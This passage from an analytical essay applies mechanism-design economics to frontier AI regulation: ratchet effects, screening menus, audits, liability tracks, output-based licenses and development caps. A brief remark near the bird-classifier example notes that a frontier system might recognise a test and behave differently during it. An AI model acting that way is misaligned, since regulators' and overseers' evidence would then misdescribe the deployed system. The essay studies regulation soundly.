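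A firm can exploit this by making withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a break-up costlier by starting to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform. They prove that, under certain conditions, a firm free to choose the cost of reversal sets it higher than is best for society. In the running example, a firm with a dangerous system still has 7.5 of profit to earn after the first quarter. It can protect that profit by tying the system into services that customers cannot quickly replace, until k exceeds 30. The regulator may well guess the firm's motive, but withdrawal would now cost more than the harm it prevents. A credible promise to withdraw the system anyway would remove that motive, but the regulator would have to say in advance how much integration is too much.

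### Why firms hide low costs

The second loss from waiting comes from the ratchet effect, which gave Ambec and Coria's factories a reason to cut pollution no more than they had to. Suppose that each year a regulator requires either strict or light safeguards. Strict safeguards cost a low-cost firm 2 a year and drive a high-cost firm out of the market. Light safeguards cost neither firm anything. The regulator values strict safeguards at 5, light ones at 3 and a firm's exit at 0, and the two types of firm are equally likely.

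If the regulator doesn't know the firm's type, strict rules yield 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average and light rules yield 3, so the regulator chooses light rules. If it knew the type, it would impose strict rules only on a low-cost firm, for an average of 4.

Suppose there are two years, and in the first a customer offers a single payment of 3 to any firm that voluntarily adopts strict safeguards. Only a low-cost firm could profit from this, by 3 − 2 = 1. But accepting the offer would reveal its low costs. The regulator would then impose strict rules in the second year, because they would give it 5 instead of 3, and the firm would lose 2. The firm would be worse off by 1 overall, so it declines the offer and looks like a high-cost firm. The regulator learns nothing and gets 3 in each year.

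The low-cost firm would reveal itself only if the payment exceeded 4, twice the cost of the safeguards. If strict rules followed for five years instead of one, the payment would have to exceed 12.

The regulator would do better if it could credibly promise light rules for the second year whatever the firm did. A low-cost firm would then accept the customer's offer, and the regulator would get an average of 4 in the first year and 3 in the second, for a total of 7 instead of 6. But once the firm had adopted strict safeguards, the regulator could gain 2 by breaking its promise, and a firm that foresaw this would not believe the promise.

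Economists first studied the ratchet effect in planned economies, where managers held back output because planners would respond to a good year with a higher target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner that cannot commit to how it will revise a firm's rewards. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to underproduce. The planner can induce the firm to reveal its productivity by offering a larger first-period bonus per unit of output than it would in a one-period relationship. In the model, this is sometimes the planner's best choice, but in other cases the planner does better to let the firm hide its productivity.

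Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved a stronger result for a firm whose efficiency can lie anywhere in a range. If the regulator can offer only one contract at a time, no first-period contract gets every type to reveal itself. If one did, the regulator would know each firm's efficiency exactly and would leave it no profit in the second period. A firm that acted as if it were slightly less efficient would lose almost nothing in the first period, because a small change from its best choice hardly affects its profit. Its second-period gain would be proportional to how far it had misled the regulator. For a small enough pretense the gain exceeds the loss, so every firm would want to imitate one slightly less efficient than itself.

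A regulator that could commit would offer the same contract in both periods and promise to ignore what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole argue that regulators often cannot commit, because a government cannot bind its successors and because nobody can write a contract in advance for technologies that are hard to describe before they exist. Both reasons apply to frontier AI.

The ratchet effect arises only if a firm's costs this year help predict its costs next year. In the example, let r be the probability that a low-cost firm is still low-cost a year later. Strict rules would then yield 5r, so the regulator would impose them only if r were above 0.6. Some safeguards may have to be rebuilt for each new generation of models, which would make past costs a poor predictor of future ones. The skill of a firm's security staff probably changes more slowly, so the firm has more reason to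 hide it.

### Investments that a later rule can punish

Waiting can discourage investment even if the regulator knows everything about the firm. Suppose a firm can spend 4 on a secure data center that will earn it 6. Once the firm has built it, the regulator can demand extra safeguards costing 5, because the firm would rather operate and earn 1 than close. The firm can't recover the 4 it spent, so the regulator has no reason to take it into account. A firm that expects this demand won't build, because it would lose 3 overall. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the regulator made a binding promise beforehand to demand safeguards costing no more than 1.5, the firm would gain at least 0.5, so it would build.

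However, whether a late rule discourages investment depends on the kind of rule. D'Amato and Dijkstra's *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information* studies a single polluting firm that can buy a cleaner technology. The firm knows whether the technology would be cheap or expensive to run, but the regulator does not. Society is better off in either case if the firm invests. The regulator sets either a quota, which caps the firm's emissions, or a tax on each unit emitted, and does so before or after the firm decides whether to invest.

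A numerical example with no hidden information explains the main result. A firm emits 10 units of pollution, and cutting emissions by a units costs it a² / 2. The remaining pollution does damage of (10 − a)² / 2. The new technology reduces the cost of any cut to a quarter but costs 7 to install. Without it, the best cut for society is 5 units, and the total cost of cuts and damage is 25. With it, the best cut is 8 units and the total is 17, including installation, so the firm should invest. The table shows what the firm saves on cuts and taxes by investing.

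| Policy | Firm's saving from investing | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|
| Quota fixed before: cut 8 units | 24 | Yes |
| Quota set after: cut 5 units without the technology, 8 with it | 4.5 | No |
| Tax fixed before: 2 per unit | 6 | No |
| Tax set after: 5 per unit without the technology, 2 with it | 25.5 | Yes |

If the regulator waits until the firm has chosen its technology, a quota discourages investment because the regulator demands larger cuts once cuts are cheap, whereas a tax encourages it. A firm with the new technology pollutes less, so an additional unit of pollution does less damage and the regulator lowers the tax to match. If the regulator fixes the policy first, a demanding quota makes the old technology very expensive to keep, while under a low tax the firm can keep it and pay for its pollution. The regulator could get the firm to invest by fixing the tax at 2.2 instead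 of 2, with only a small loss to society. The loss is larger when the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs, because the tax must be high enough to persuade even a firm that would find the new technology expensive to run.

D'Amato and Dijkstra find the same pattern when costs are hidden. Committing in advance generally leads to higher welfare than waiting under quotas and lower welfare under taxes, although for some installation costs the comparison could go either way. A regulator that sets a quota late gains little from what it learns. If both the low-cost and high-cost types invest, the regulator learns nothing from their investment. If only the low-cost type invests, the regulator can identify the high-cost type but would usually have preferred that type to invest too.

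In a 1988 model by Dennis Yao, an industry does too little research so that the regulator will doubt its ability and set an easier standard later. The regulator responds by setting a stricter standard at the start, to make up for the lost research. Ambec and Coria instead advise beginning with a loose standard and learning from it.

What a regulator loses by waiting also depends on the number of firms. D'Amato and Dijkstra, in *Technology Choice and Environmental Regulation under Asymmetric Information*, consider an industry of many small firms whose running costs are either all high or all low. The regulator can infer which from the share of firms that invest, and no single firm is large enough to affect that inference or the policy. Waiting then achieves the best outcome for society, while committing in advance does not.

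Frontier AI has only a few developers, and each can expect its choices to influence the rules, so the single-firm model is probably the better guide. Most AI safety rules resemble quotas because they set a standard that firms must meet, so setting them late would probably discourage investment. A charge that fell as a system became safer would reward that investment, but the regulator would need to measure safety about as well as it can measure emissions from a chimney.

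### When to promise not to reopen a decision

A firm may also hold back a beneficial system because the regulator could later withdraw it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren work out when this risk means a regulator should approve an activity and commit never to review the decision.

Suppose a system would bring society a benefit of 10 if safe and a harm of 40 if dangerous, but would earn the firm only 1 over its life. The chance of danger is 0.1, and neither the firm nor the regulator yet knows whether the system is safe. Any danger comes to light after a quarter of the system's life, and withdrawal would then cost the firm 12. The firm expects to earn 0.25 in the first quarter and 0.9 × 0.75 afterwards, and to pay 0.1 × 12 for withdrawal. Its expected profit is −0.275, so it never releases the system and society gets 0. If the regulator promised never to reopen its approval, the firm would release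 the system and society's expected gain would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

Compensation would work better than this promise. If the regulator kept its power to withdraw the system but paid the firm 3 whenever it did so, the firm could expect a small profit. Society would get 9 − 0.1 × (10 + 12) = 6.8, if the payment itself wastes nothing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren recommend giving up review only where compensation is infeasible. A promise to review leniently would be much harder for outsiders to check than a promise not to reverse an approval, because they would have to determine what standard the regulator had applied.

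The promise makes sense only if the activity is good for society on average, and at the running example's prior of 0.3 it is not. The firm must also capture much less of the benefit than society does. That may be true of a cheap tool for diagnosing rare diseases, but it is less likely for a firm's most profitable model.

Hidden information weakens the case further. If the firm in this example knew whether its system was safe, it would release a safe system because it would expect no withdrawal. It would hold back a dangerous one because it would expect to earn 0.25 and then pay 12. Review would deter only the dangerous release, and society would get 9, assuming the regulator never withdraws a safe system by mistake.

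Review may also improve the firm's conduct after approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider a merged company that alone knows how much the merger has reduced its costs. The company may charge less than it would like to persuade the regulator that the merger was efficient, which benefits customers. The lower price can also reveal useful information if the company profits more from a merger that is better for society. An AI firm that earns as much from a dangerous system as from a safe one would have just as much reason to act with restraint in either case, so the regulator could not infer from its restraint that the system was safe.

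### Standards that bind firms to one another

The regulator's commitment can also help firms that cannot make binding promises to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm that adapts it to a particular use such as medical screening. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The regulator and both firms have full information.

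In the simplest version, the developer brings the system to safety level x at a cost of x², and the downstream firm raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². The product then earns y, and the two firms bargain over how to split it, but an equal split is enough to show both of the paper's main effects.

| Minimum safety | Developer's level (x) | Final level (y) | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
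|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak standard lowers safety even though it is below the level the firms would have reached without it. Without a standard, the developer invests because any safety it leaves out will also be missing from the final product. Once the law requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49, the developer can invest nothing and leave the downstream firm to make the whole investment.

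When standards apply to both firms, each invests more than it would have chosen to and earns more as a result. The firms could agree to these investment levels privately, but the downstream firm moves last and would gain by investing less than it had promised. Legal standards prevent this, which may be one reason some firms call for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in the simple version whenever each firm gets some share of the revenue. They also numerically solved nearly 50,000 cases of a second version, in which firms also choose how well the system performs, and found both effects there too. The benefit to firms depends on the assumption that a safer product earns more. If the harm falls on outsiders and customers won't pay to prevent it, as in the running example, a higher standard only adds to both firms' costs.

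We can use the paper's formulas to work out what happens when a regulator waits, though the paper doesn't consider this case. With an equal split, a regulator who cared only about safety could require a safety level of 1 from the developer and 2 from the downstream firm, and both would just break even. If the regulator instead waited until the developer had invested, and then set the strictest standard the downstream firm could meet without a loss, the developer would invest 0.375 and final safety would be 1.125. Safety would be 0.875 lower because the regulator could no longer require anything of the developer.

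Hidden information could undo these gains in two ways. First, the regulator may not know how much safety costs the developer. If safety costs 4x² instead of x², the developer would lose 0.5 under the standards of 0.5 and 1, so it would stay out of the market and there would be no product. Without regulation, it would have invested a little and made a profit.

The regulator may also be unable to see how much safety work the developer has done. If it could check only the final product, a standard of 1 would still produce safety of 1, but the developer would reduce its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.29. The downstream firm would have to make up the difference and would earn nothing, so it would no longer have a reason to welcome the standard.

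## Rules fixed in advance that make firms reveal what they know

A regulator who doesn't know what safety costs a firm, or whether its system is dangerous, can publish several sets of terms and let the firm choose. Economists call this screening and the set of options a menu. Car insurers screen drivers by offering a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with a small deductible. Careful drivers tend to buy the cheap policy, so the insurer can infer something about how carefully a customer drives that it could not have learned by asking. A menu is a kind of contingent rule, so a regulator who can commit to the right one does at least as well as one who waits and responds.

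### What a menu has to satisfy

Suppose the regulator intends option A for firms with safe systems and option B for firms with dangerous ones. Let U(safe, A) be what a firm with a safe system earns from option A, and define the other combinations the same way. A firm that takes neither option earns 0. The menu must meet two pairs of conditions.

Incentive constraints: U(safe, A) ≥ U(safe, B) and U(dangerous, B) ≥ U(dangerous, A).

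Participation constraints: U(safe, A) ≥ 0 and U(dangerous, B) ≥ 0.

In words, no firm gains by taking the option meant for the other type, and no firm would rather stay out altogether.

A theorem called the revelation principle shows that a regulator cannot learn more through a complex procedure, such as several rounds of questions or bargaining, than by asking the firm its type and promising an outcome for each answer. For any procedure, the regulator can work out what each type of firm would do and promise that type the outcome it would have reached. A firm that lied would get another type's outcome, but it could have acted like that type under the original procedure and preferred not to. So a regulator looking for the best rules only has to compare menus that have one option per type and meet the constraints above.

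In the running example, no menu works if the regulator can only allow or block, because both types gain equally from approval. The regulator needs an option that is worth more to one type than to the other.

### Information rent

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a monopolist that knows its costs and a regulator that does not. The regulator publishes the price it will set and the subsidy it will pay for each cost the firm might report. It chooses these prices and subsidies to maximize a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit, provided that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting. Baron and Myerson also mention a simpler scheme, in which the firm sets the price itself and receives the entire social surplus. The firm would then choose the price that is best for society, but consumers would get none of the surplus.

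The firm's information rent is the advantage it gains from its private knowledge. *Module 3*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on natural monopolies, works through a related model by Laffont and Tirole. In this example, a government needs a project that would cost a low-cost firm 20 and a high-cost firm 25, and the two types are equally likely. Either type can reduce the cost by e through effort that the government can't see, which costs the firm e² / 20. The government observes the final cost, reimburses it and adds a fee.

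If the government knew the firm's type, it would ask for a cost reduction of 10 and pay a fee of 5, which just covers the firm's effort. The government would pay a total of 15 for a low-cost firm or 20 for a high-cost one, or 17.5 on average. If the government offered the same terms without knowing the type, a low-cost firm could pose as a high-cost one. It would reach the high-cost firm's required final cost of 15 by saving only 5, at an effort cost of 1.25, and keep 3.75 of the fee. To prevent this, the government could pay the low-cost firm an extra 3.75 for revealing its type, which raises the average total to about 19.4. The following menu is cheaper.

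| Option intended for | Final cost | Fee | Low-cost firm's profit | High-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm | 10 | 6.25 | 1.25 | −5 |
| High-cost firm | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The government now pays 18.75 on average. It asks a high-cost firm to save only 5, although saving 10 would be more efficient, because the easier target comes with a smaller fee, which gives a low-cost firm less reason to pretend its costs are high. The information rent falls from 3.75 to 1.25.

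A regulator that requires safeguards without knowing what they cost each firm has a similar choice. It can ask less of firms that find safety expensive, or leave more profit to firms that find it cheap. But regulators seldom pay AI firms, so they usually have to provide the benefit in another form, such as faster approval or permission to sell a product.

Audits can reduce the rent that firms earn from their private information. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), firms that report high costs get a higher price, so the regulator audits those firms and orders a refund if their costs turn out to be lower than their reports implied. An AI firm benefits from claiming that its system is safe, so regulators should audit that claim.

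### A two-track menu

Suppose track A allows a full release if the system passes an audit, which flags half of all dangerous systems and no safe ones. If the audit flags the system, the regulator blocks it and fines the firm F. Track B requires no audit but allows only a restricted release, perhaps to a few vetted customers, which earns the firm 3 whether its system is safe or dangerous.

On track A, a firm with a dangerous system expects to earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5F = 5 − 0.5F. It therefore chooses track B if the fine is at least 4 (assuming indifferent firms do what the regulator wants). A firm with a safe system earns 10 on track A whatever the fine.

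If the audit also flags one safe system in ten, a firm with a safe system expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1F = 9 − 0.1F on track A, where F is the fine. It does at least as well there as on track B, where it gets 3, only if the fine is at most 60.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let d be the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. A firm that chooses track A instead of B earns 7 more if it passes, but a flag costs it the 10 from release plus the fine. A dangerous firm therefore prefers B if d(10 + F) ≥ 7, and a safe firm prefers A if a(10 + F) ≤ 7. Both hold if

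7 / d − 10 ≤ F ≤ 7 / a − 10.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fines that separate the types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 or more |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 to 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 to 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 25 to 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

If the audit flags safe and dangerous systems at the same rate, both types of firm expect the same payoff from track A at every fine, so they rank the tracks the same way. When both rates are 0.1, both types choose A if the fine is below 60 and B if it is above. At exactly 60 both are indifferent and would choose differently only by chance. A larger fine can make up for an audit that catches few dangerous systems, but only if the audit flags safe systems less often.

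Suppose a restricted release of a dangerous system does harm of 12 instead of 40. With no false alarms, the menu yields society a net benefit of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4. Auditing every system without fines, and allowing those that pass, would yield 7 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 1.

The regulator could get the full 7 by dropping track B and raising the fine to 10, since a firm with a dangerous system would then stay out. Track B gives such a firm an information rent of 3, which a fully informed regulator would not give, but it lowers the necessary fine from 10 to 4. Offering track B is therefore worthwhile only if the law limits fines or the firm couldn't pay a larger one. If F is the largest possible fine and d is the chance that an audit catches a dangerous system, track B must be worth at least 10 − d(10 + F) to the firm. With a maximum fine of 4 and an audit that catches one dangerous system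 in five, that minimum is 7.2, and track B's restrictions may have to be light for a release to be worth that much.

The menu also depends on the regulator's commitment to honor it. Once a firm has chosen track B, the regulator can infer that its system is dangerous and would rather block it than accept harm of 12. A firm that expects this won't choose track B, for the same reason that firms hide low costs under the ratchet effect. American policy in 2026 gave firms little assurance of such commitment. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Under those conditions,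 a firm can't predict how the government will respond if it admits a danger.

### Fryer's proposal for AI

In March 2026 Fryer proposed a menu of this kind for AI. *WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of his article, describes two tracks. On the audit track, a firm gives a certified auditor full access and gets lighter compliance duties in return. On the liability track, nobody inspects the firm, but it must pay penalties that match the cost to society of any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. An audit would be a small burden for a safe firm but would ruin one with something to hide, so risky firms would choose liability.

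Fryer argues that existing laws can do more harm than they prevent. He says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that selected more on merit than people alone did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns hiring software, so it is weak evidence of how frontier firms would respond. The case for his menu rests mostly on the theory.

If liability worked perfectly, the regulator wouldn't need the audit track, because no firm would pay for harm of 40 to earn 10. The menu could help where liability works badly, such as when a disaster costs more than the firm owns.

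Suppose one dangerous system in ten causes a disaster costing 400 and the others do no harm, so the average harm from a dangerous system is still 40. A firm that can pay at most 50 in damages expects to pay 5 if it releases a dangerous system on the liability track, which leaves it an expected gain of 5. On the audit track, with a detection rate of 0.5 and a fine of 20, it would expect to lose 5. It therefore chooses liability, as intended, and releases the system. If firms with safe systems choose the audit track for its lighter duties, the regulator learns every firm's type. But firms still release every system, so society gets −5, the same as if the regulator had allowed them all.

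Liability would deter this firm only if it could pay at least 100. Compulsory insurance might supply the money, but the insurer would have to find out which systems were dangerous. The regulator could also limit the size of releases on the liability track, which would make that track more like the restricted track in the earlier menu.

*WSJ Opinion* acknowledges that some firms don't know their own type, such as start-ups that are still learning about their systems. Suppose the audit in the restricted-release menu has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and a firm's internal tests catch 80 percent of dangerous systems. After a clean result, the firm puts the chance of danger at about 0.08 and expects the audit to flag its system with probability 0.13. It chooses track A if the fine is at most about 43. The menu now sorts firms by what they believe, so about 8 percent of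 the systems on track A are dangerous. The audit misses half of those, or more if it tends to miss the same dangers as the internal tests. OpenAI's leaders, who in mid-July 2026 didn't know what their own agents had done, might have chosen track A in good faith.

The size of the fine also affects whether firms test. A firm that has run no tests puts the chance of danger at 0.3 and chooses track A only if the fine is at most about 22. With a fine of 30, firms choose track B for untested systems and track A for those with clean results, so a firm can earn more by testing first. With a fine of 15, firms choose track A for untested systems as well.

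Firms will contest audit results that cost them this much. Suppose that appeals overturn 60 percent of all flags, whether right or wrong. The detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.04, so the fine has to be between 25 and 165. The menu still works, but the minimum fine is six times as large, which gives firms even more reason to appeal. If firms with dangerous systems fight harder and overturn 80 percent of correct flags, while all false alarms stand, both rates are 0.1 and no fine works. An appeals body that overturned only mistakes would widen the range of workable fines. Much therefore depends on whether the people who hear appeals can judge the technical evidence or the better-funded side usually wins.

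### Rules based only on a model's outputs

Fryer's auditor sees inside the firm, but trade secrets may limit a regulator to black-box evidence, meaning a model's outputs when queried. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when rules based on such evidence can keep every non-compliant firm out of the market without driving away any compliant one.

In their model, a firm pays an entry fee and picks a license from a menu. Each license sets how much the firm may charge, up to a cap, based on how its AI model performs in tests. The menu should include at least one license that earns a compliant firm more than the fee, but a non-compliant firm should expect to earn no more than the fee from any license, so that it stays out.

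A regulator can easily enforce a single limit in this way. Suppose the license fee is 15 and a model complies if it fails fewer than 5 percent of test prompts. The license lets a firm earn 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8, if its model passes one randomly chosen prompt, and nothing if the model fails. A firm whose model fails 4 percent of prompts expects to earn about 15.2, which is more than the fee, so it buys the license, while a firm whose model fails 8 percent expects only about 14.5 and does not.

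Now suppose the rule requires two kinds of failure, such as writing malware and giving instructions for a weapon, to each stay below 5 percent. The firm has two models.

| Service | Malware failures | Weapon failures | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8% | 0% | No |
| Model 2 | 0% | 8% | No |
| Each query goes to either model at random | 4% | 4% | Yes |

A license based on one random prompt pays the mixed service the average of what it pays the two models. If neither model can earn back the fee, the mixed service can't either. Nor can an honest single model with failure rates of 4 and 4 percent, because it produces the same evidence as the mixed service. If the mixed service can earn more than the fee, so can at least one of the two non-compliant models. So no license of this kind can admit the honest model and exclude both non-compliant ones, whatever amounts it pays.

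Singh and colleagues prove more generally that a menu of licenses can keep out exactly the non-compliant firms if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex, which statisticians call a credal set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Checklists usually violate convexity, because a model that fails any single item is non-compliant, but a mixture of models that fail different items may pass them all.

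The impossibility in the example holds only when the regulator judges the service by one draw of evidence. A regulator who ran thousands of independent prompts could tell failure rates of 4 and 4 percent from rates of 8 and 0, and could license only the mixed service. But then a firm with two bad models could get a license by switching between them at random. Singh and colleagues simulated this with three prohibited distributions of test results. A firm that mixed all three got a license when the regulator tested against each distribution separately, but not when the regulator tested against every possible mixture.

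Whether mixing is a real evasion depends on the danger. For ordinary errors, users of the mixed service face the lower failure rates the rule requires. But an attacker who wants malware can repeat the request until the weaker model answers.

A regulator could ban all mixtures of non-compliant models, but this would also exclude the honest model with rates of 4 and 4 percent. It could instead replace the separate limits with a single limit on total failures. All the services in the table fail 8 percent of the time, so none would meet a total limit of 5 percent, and the firm would gain nothing by mixing. But this rule would count weapon and malware failures equally unless the regulator gave weapon failures more weight.

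Singh and colleagues also tried a workable set of licenses on image classifiers that told waterbirds from landbirds. The license of a classifier trained to rely less on misleading backgrounds rose to the cap of 250, while a classifier that often relied on them never earned back the fee of 15. Unlike a bird classifier, a frontier system that recognizes a test might behave differently during it, and the regulator's evidence would then not describe the system the public uses.

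### When the firm learns as it develops

With all these menus, the firm chooses after it has learned what it can about its system. But a firm keeps learning during development, and the regulator may not know how fast or how much. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed payoff, whatever the firm's learning process is.

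In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The firm privately learns more about which it is as it develops the technology, and it can stop at any level but can't undo what it has developed. Given the same belief about harm, the firm wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator can tax or subsidize each level of development but can't make payments depend on whether the technology proves harmful, since the harm may come to light too late or the firm may be unable to pay.

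Suppose that each unit of development earns the firm 1 if the technology is beneficial and costs it 1 if it is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, except that a harmful technology developed to level l does additional damage of 0.1 × l². Both sides start with a 0.6 probability that it is beneficial. The firm then expects 0.2 per unit and would continue as far as it could. Society expects

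0.2l − 0.04l²,

which is highest at level 2.5, falls to zero at level 5 and reaches −380 at level 100.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from a fixed fee for starting, no tax on development up to a certain level, and a hard cap at that level. Here the cap is 5 and the fee is 1, which is all that the firm expects to earn by developing up to the cap. If the firm learns nothing, society breaks even on the technology and the regulator collects the fee, for a total of 1. (A regulator who placed little value on revenue would set the cap closer to 2.5.)

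Anything the firm learns can only help. Suppose that after paying the fee, the firm discovers with probability 0.25 that the technology is harmful, and otherwise becomes 80 percent confident that the technology is beneficial. The firm stops at once if it finds harm and otherwise goes to the cap, where society's expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 − 0.02 × 25 = 2.5. Including the fee, the regulator's average payoff rises from 1 to about 2.9.

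The regulator does not tax development below the cap because the firm is more eager to develop than the regulator is. If the firm chooses to stop, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. A tax on each further unit could make the firm stop when continuing would benefit society.

The cap is there because a firm may be optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. If a tax of 0.5 per unit replaced the cap and there were no fee, a firm that was 80 percent confident the technology was beneficial would continue without limit, because it would expect 0.6 per unit before tax. At level 100, society would expect to lose 140 and the regulator would have collected only 50 in tax, and the loss would grow with every further level. A tax above 1 per unit would prevent this, but it would stop even a firm that was certain the technology was beneficial.

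A linear tax, or no regulation at all, performs worst when a technology's dangers appear as rare disasters. Each stage without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, just enough to continue to the next, and if the technology is harmful, the disaster may come only at a very high level. A tax that rises steeply enough also limits the loss, and Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the hard cap as the extreme version of such a tax. For ordinary monopolies, Guo and Shmaya likewise find that a regulator who knows little about the market and cares only about consumers should cap the price.

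A menu of tax schedules wouldn't improve the guarantee in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, because the regulator there cannot audit or otherwise check what the firm claims to have learned. The two-track menu worked only because an audit made track A worth less to a firm with a dangerous system.

Society gives up some benefit for this guarantee when the firm's optimism is justified. At 80 percent confidence, the best level of development for society in the example is 15, where society would expect 4.5 instead of the 2.5 it gets at the cap. The cap also requires a measure of development that the regulator can observe. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the amount of computation used to train a model, but a firm that finds better training methods can build a more dangerous system with the same computation, so a fixed limit would become looser as methods improve.

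Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the cap as its beliefs change. They compare this with regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials of new products under relaxed rules. More than 50 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes for financial technology by 2020. The cap should respond only to what the regulator finds out for itself, not to the firm's assurances, so a regulator without its own technical staff would have little basis for changing it.

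## A firm's safety commitments as signals

In every menu so far, the regulator wrote the options. AI firms also make commitments that no law requires, such as a pledge to pause training if a test goes badly, and a regulator has to decide what to conclude from them. That conclusion depends largely on what the commitment costs the firm and when. A statement that safety comes first costs nothing, while a firm that has held a model back for two months has already borne the cost of doing so, whatever it does next. A promise to pause costs nothing until a test goes badly, when the firm must either pause or accept whatever penalty follows a breach.

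### Acts that cost something

Suppose the firm in the running example can adopt a safeguard before the regulator decides. Under this safeguard, staff stop work and investigate each time the system breaks a rule in internal use. The regulator can see that the firm does this, but not what the investigations find. A dangerous system breaks rules more often, so the safeguard costs more for a firm with a dangerous system (a "dangerous firm"). To isolate what the safeguard reveals, assume that it doesn't reduce the harm from release.

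| Cost to a safe firm | Cost to a dangerous firm | Who adopts the safeguard | Chance that the regulator then allows the system | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Safe firms only | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | All safe firms and 7 in 12 dangerous ones | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Both types | 0 | 0 |

If the safeguard costs a safe firm 2 and a dangerous firm 12, and approval is worth 10, a safe firm earns 8 by adopting it. A dangerous firm would lose 2, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard. The regulator can then allow every system with the safeguard and block the rest, which yields the full 7, or 5.6 if safe firms' spending is also counted as a cost to society.

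If the safeguard costs a dangerous firm only 6, that firm would earn 4 by imitating a safe one. But if every dangerous firm did so, the probability of danger would be 0.3 again, the regulator would block everything, and nobody would pay for the safeguard. In equilibrium, a dangerous firm imitates with a probability x that puts the regulator exactly at its cut-off:

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.2, so x = 7/12.

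The regulator is then indifferent between allowing and blocking the system. It allows the system with a probability z that makes a dangerous firm indifferent between adopting the safeguard and not, so 10z = 6 and z = 0.6. (The convention that an indifferent regulator allows the system can't hold here, because every dangerous firm would adopt the safeguard if approval were certain.) The regulator gains nothing, because the harm from the dangerous systems it allows exactly cancels the benefit from the safe ones. Firms spend 2.45 on average on the safeguard. In another equilibrium, no firm adopts the safeguard because the regulator would block the system anyway, and society also gets 0.

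A safeguard that costs neither type anything is no better than a statement, and the regulator blocks every system whatever firms say. In general, the types separate if

cost to a safe firm ≤ its profit from approval, and

cost to a dangerous firm ≥ its profit from approval.

In the running example both profits are 10, so the cost must be below 10 for a safe firm and above 10 for a dangerous one. A safeguard that cost both types 9 would be expensive, but it wouldn't show which firms are safe, because both types would have the same reason to adopt it.

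An act that costs safe and dangerous firms the same can still separate them if their profits differ. If a regulator discovers the danger and withdraws the system after 60 percent of its life, approval is worth only 6 to a dangerous firm instead of 10. An act that costs 8 would then be worthwhile for a safe firm but not for a dangerous one. A safe firm may also be able to separate itself by extending a safeguard that costs it less. If the safeguard costs a safe firm 2 and a dangerous firm 6, extending it by two-thirds would raise those costs to about 3.3 and 10, and dangerous firms would drop out.

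A safe firm pays for such proof only if the regulator would otherwise block its system. With a prior of 0.1, the regulator allows every system, so a safe firm would not pay for it.

### Promises with a penalty for breach

Suppose instead that the firm promises not to release a system that it finds to be dangerous. If it breaks the promise, outsiders discover this with probability d, and it then loses P in fines, customers or staff. A dangerous firm that releases anyway expects 10 − dP, so it keeps the promise if

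dP ≥ 10.

The penalty has to be at least 20 if the chance of discovery is one in two, and at least 100 if it is one in ten. If the condition holds, the regulator can let any firm that has made the promise release its system. Society gets the full 7, and safe firms lose nothing by making a binding promise, whereas a costly act would reduce their payoff. But the chance of discovery, d, is small for the facts a regulator most needs to know, such as internal test results.

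Firms often make such promises before training, when they don't yet know whether the system will be dangerous. The promise then can't reveal the system's type, but the firm may still gain by binding itself. Without the promise, the regulator in the running example blocks every system and the firm earns nothing. With it, the firm expects to earn 0.7 × 10 = 7. A firm that faces a more permissive regulator doesn't gain from the promise. If the prior probability of danger is 0.1, the firm earns 10 without the promise and expects only 9 with it.

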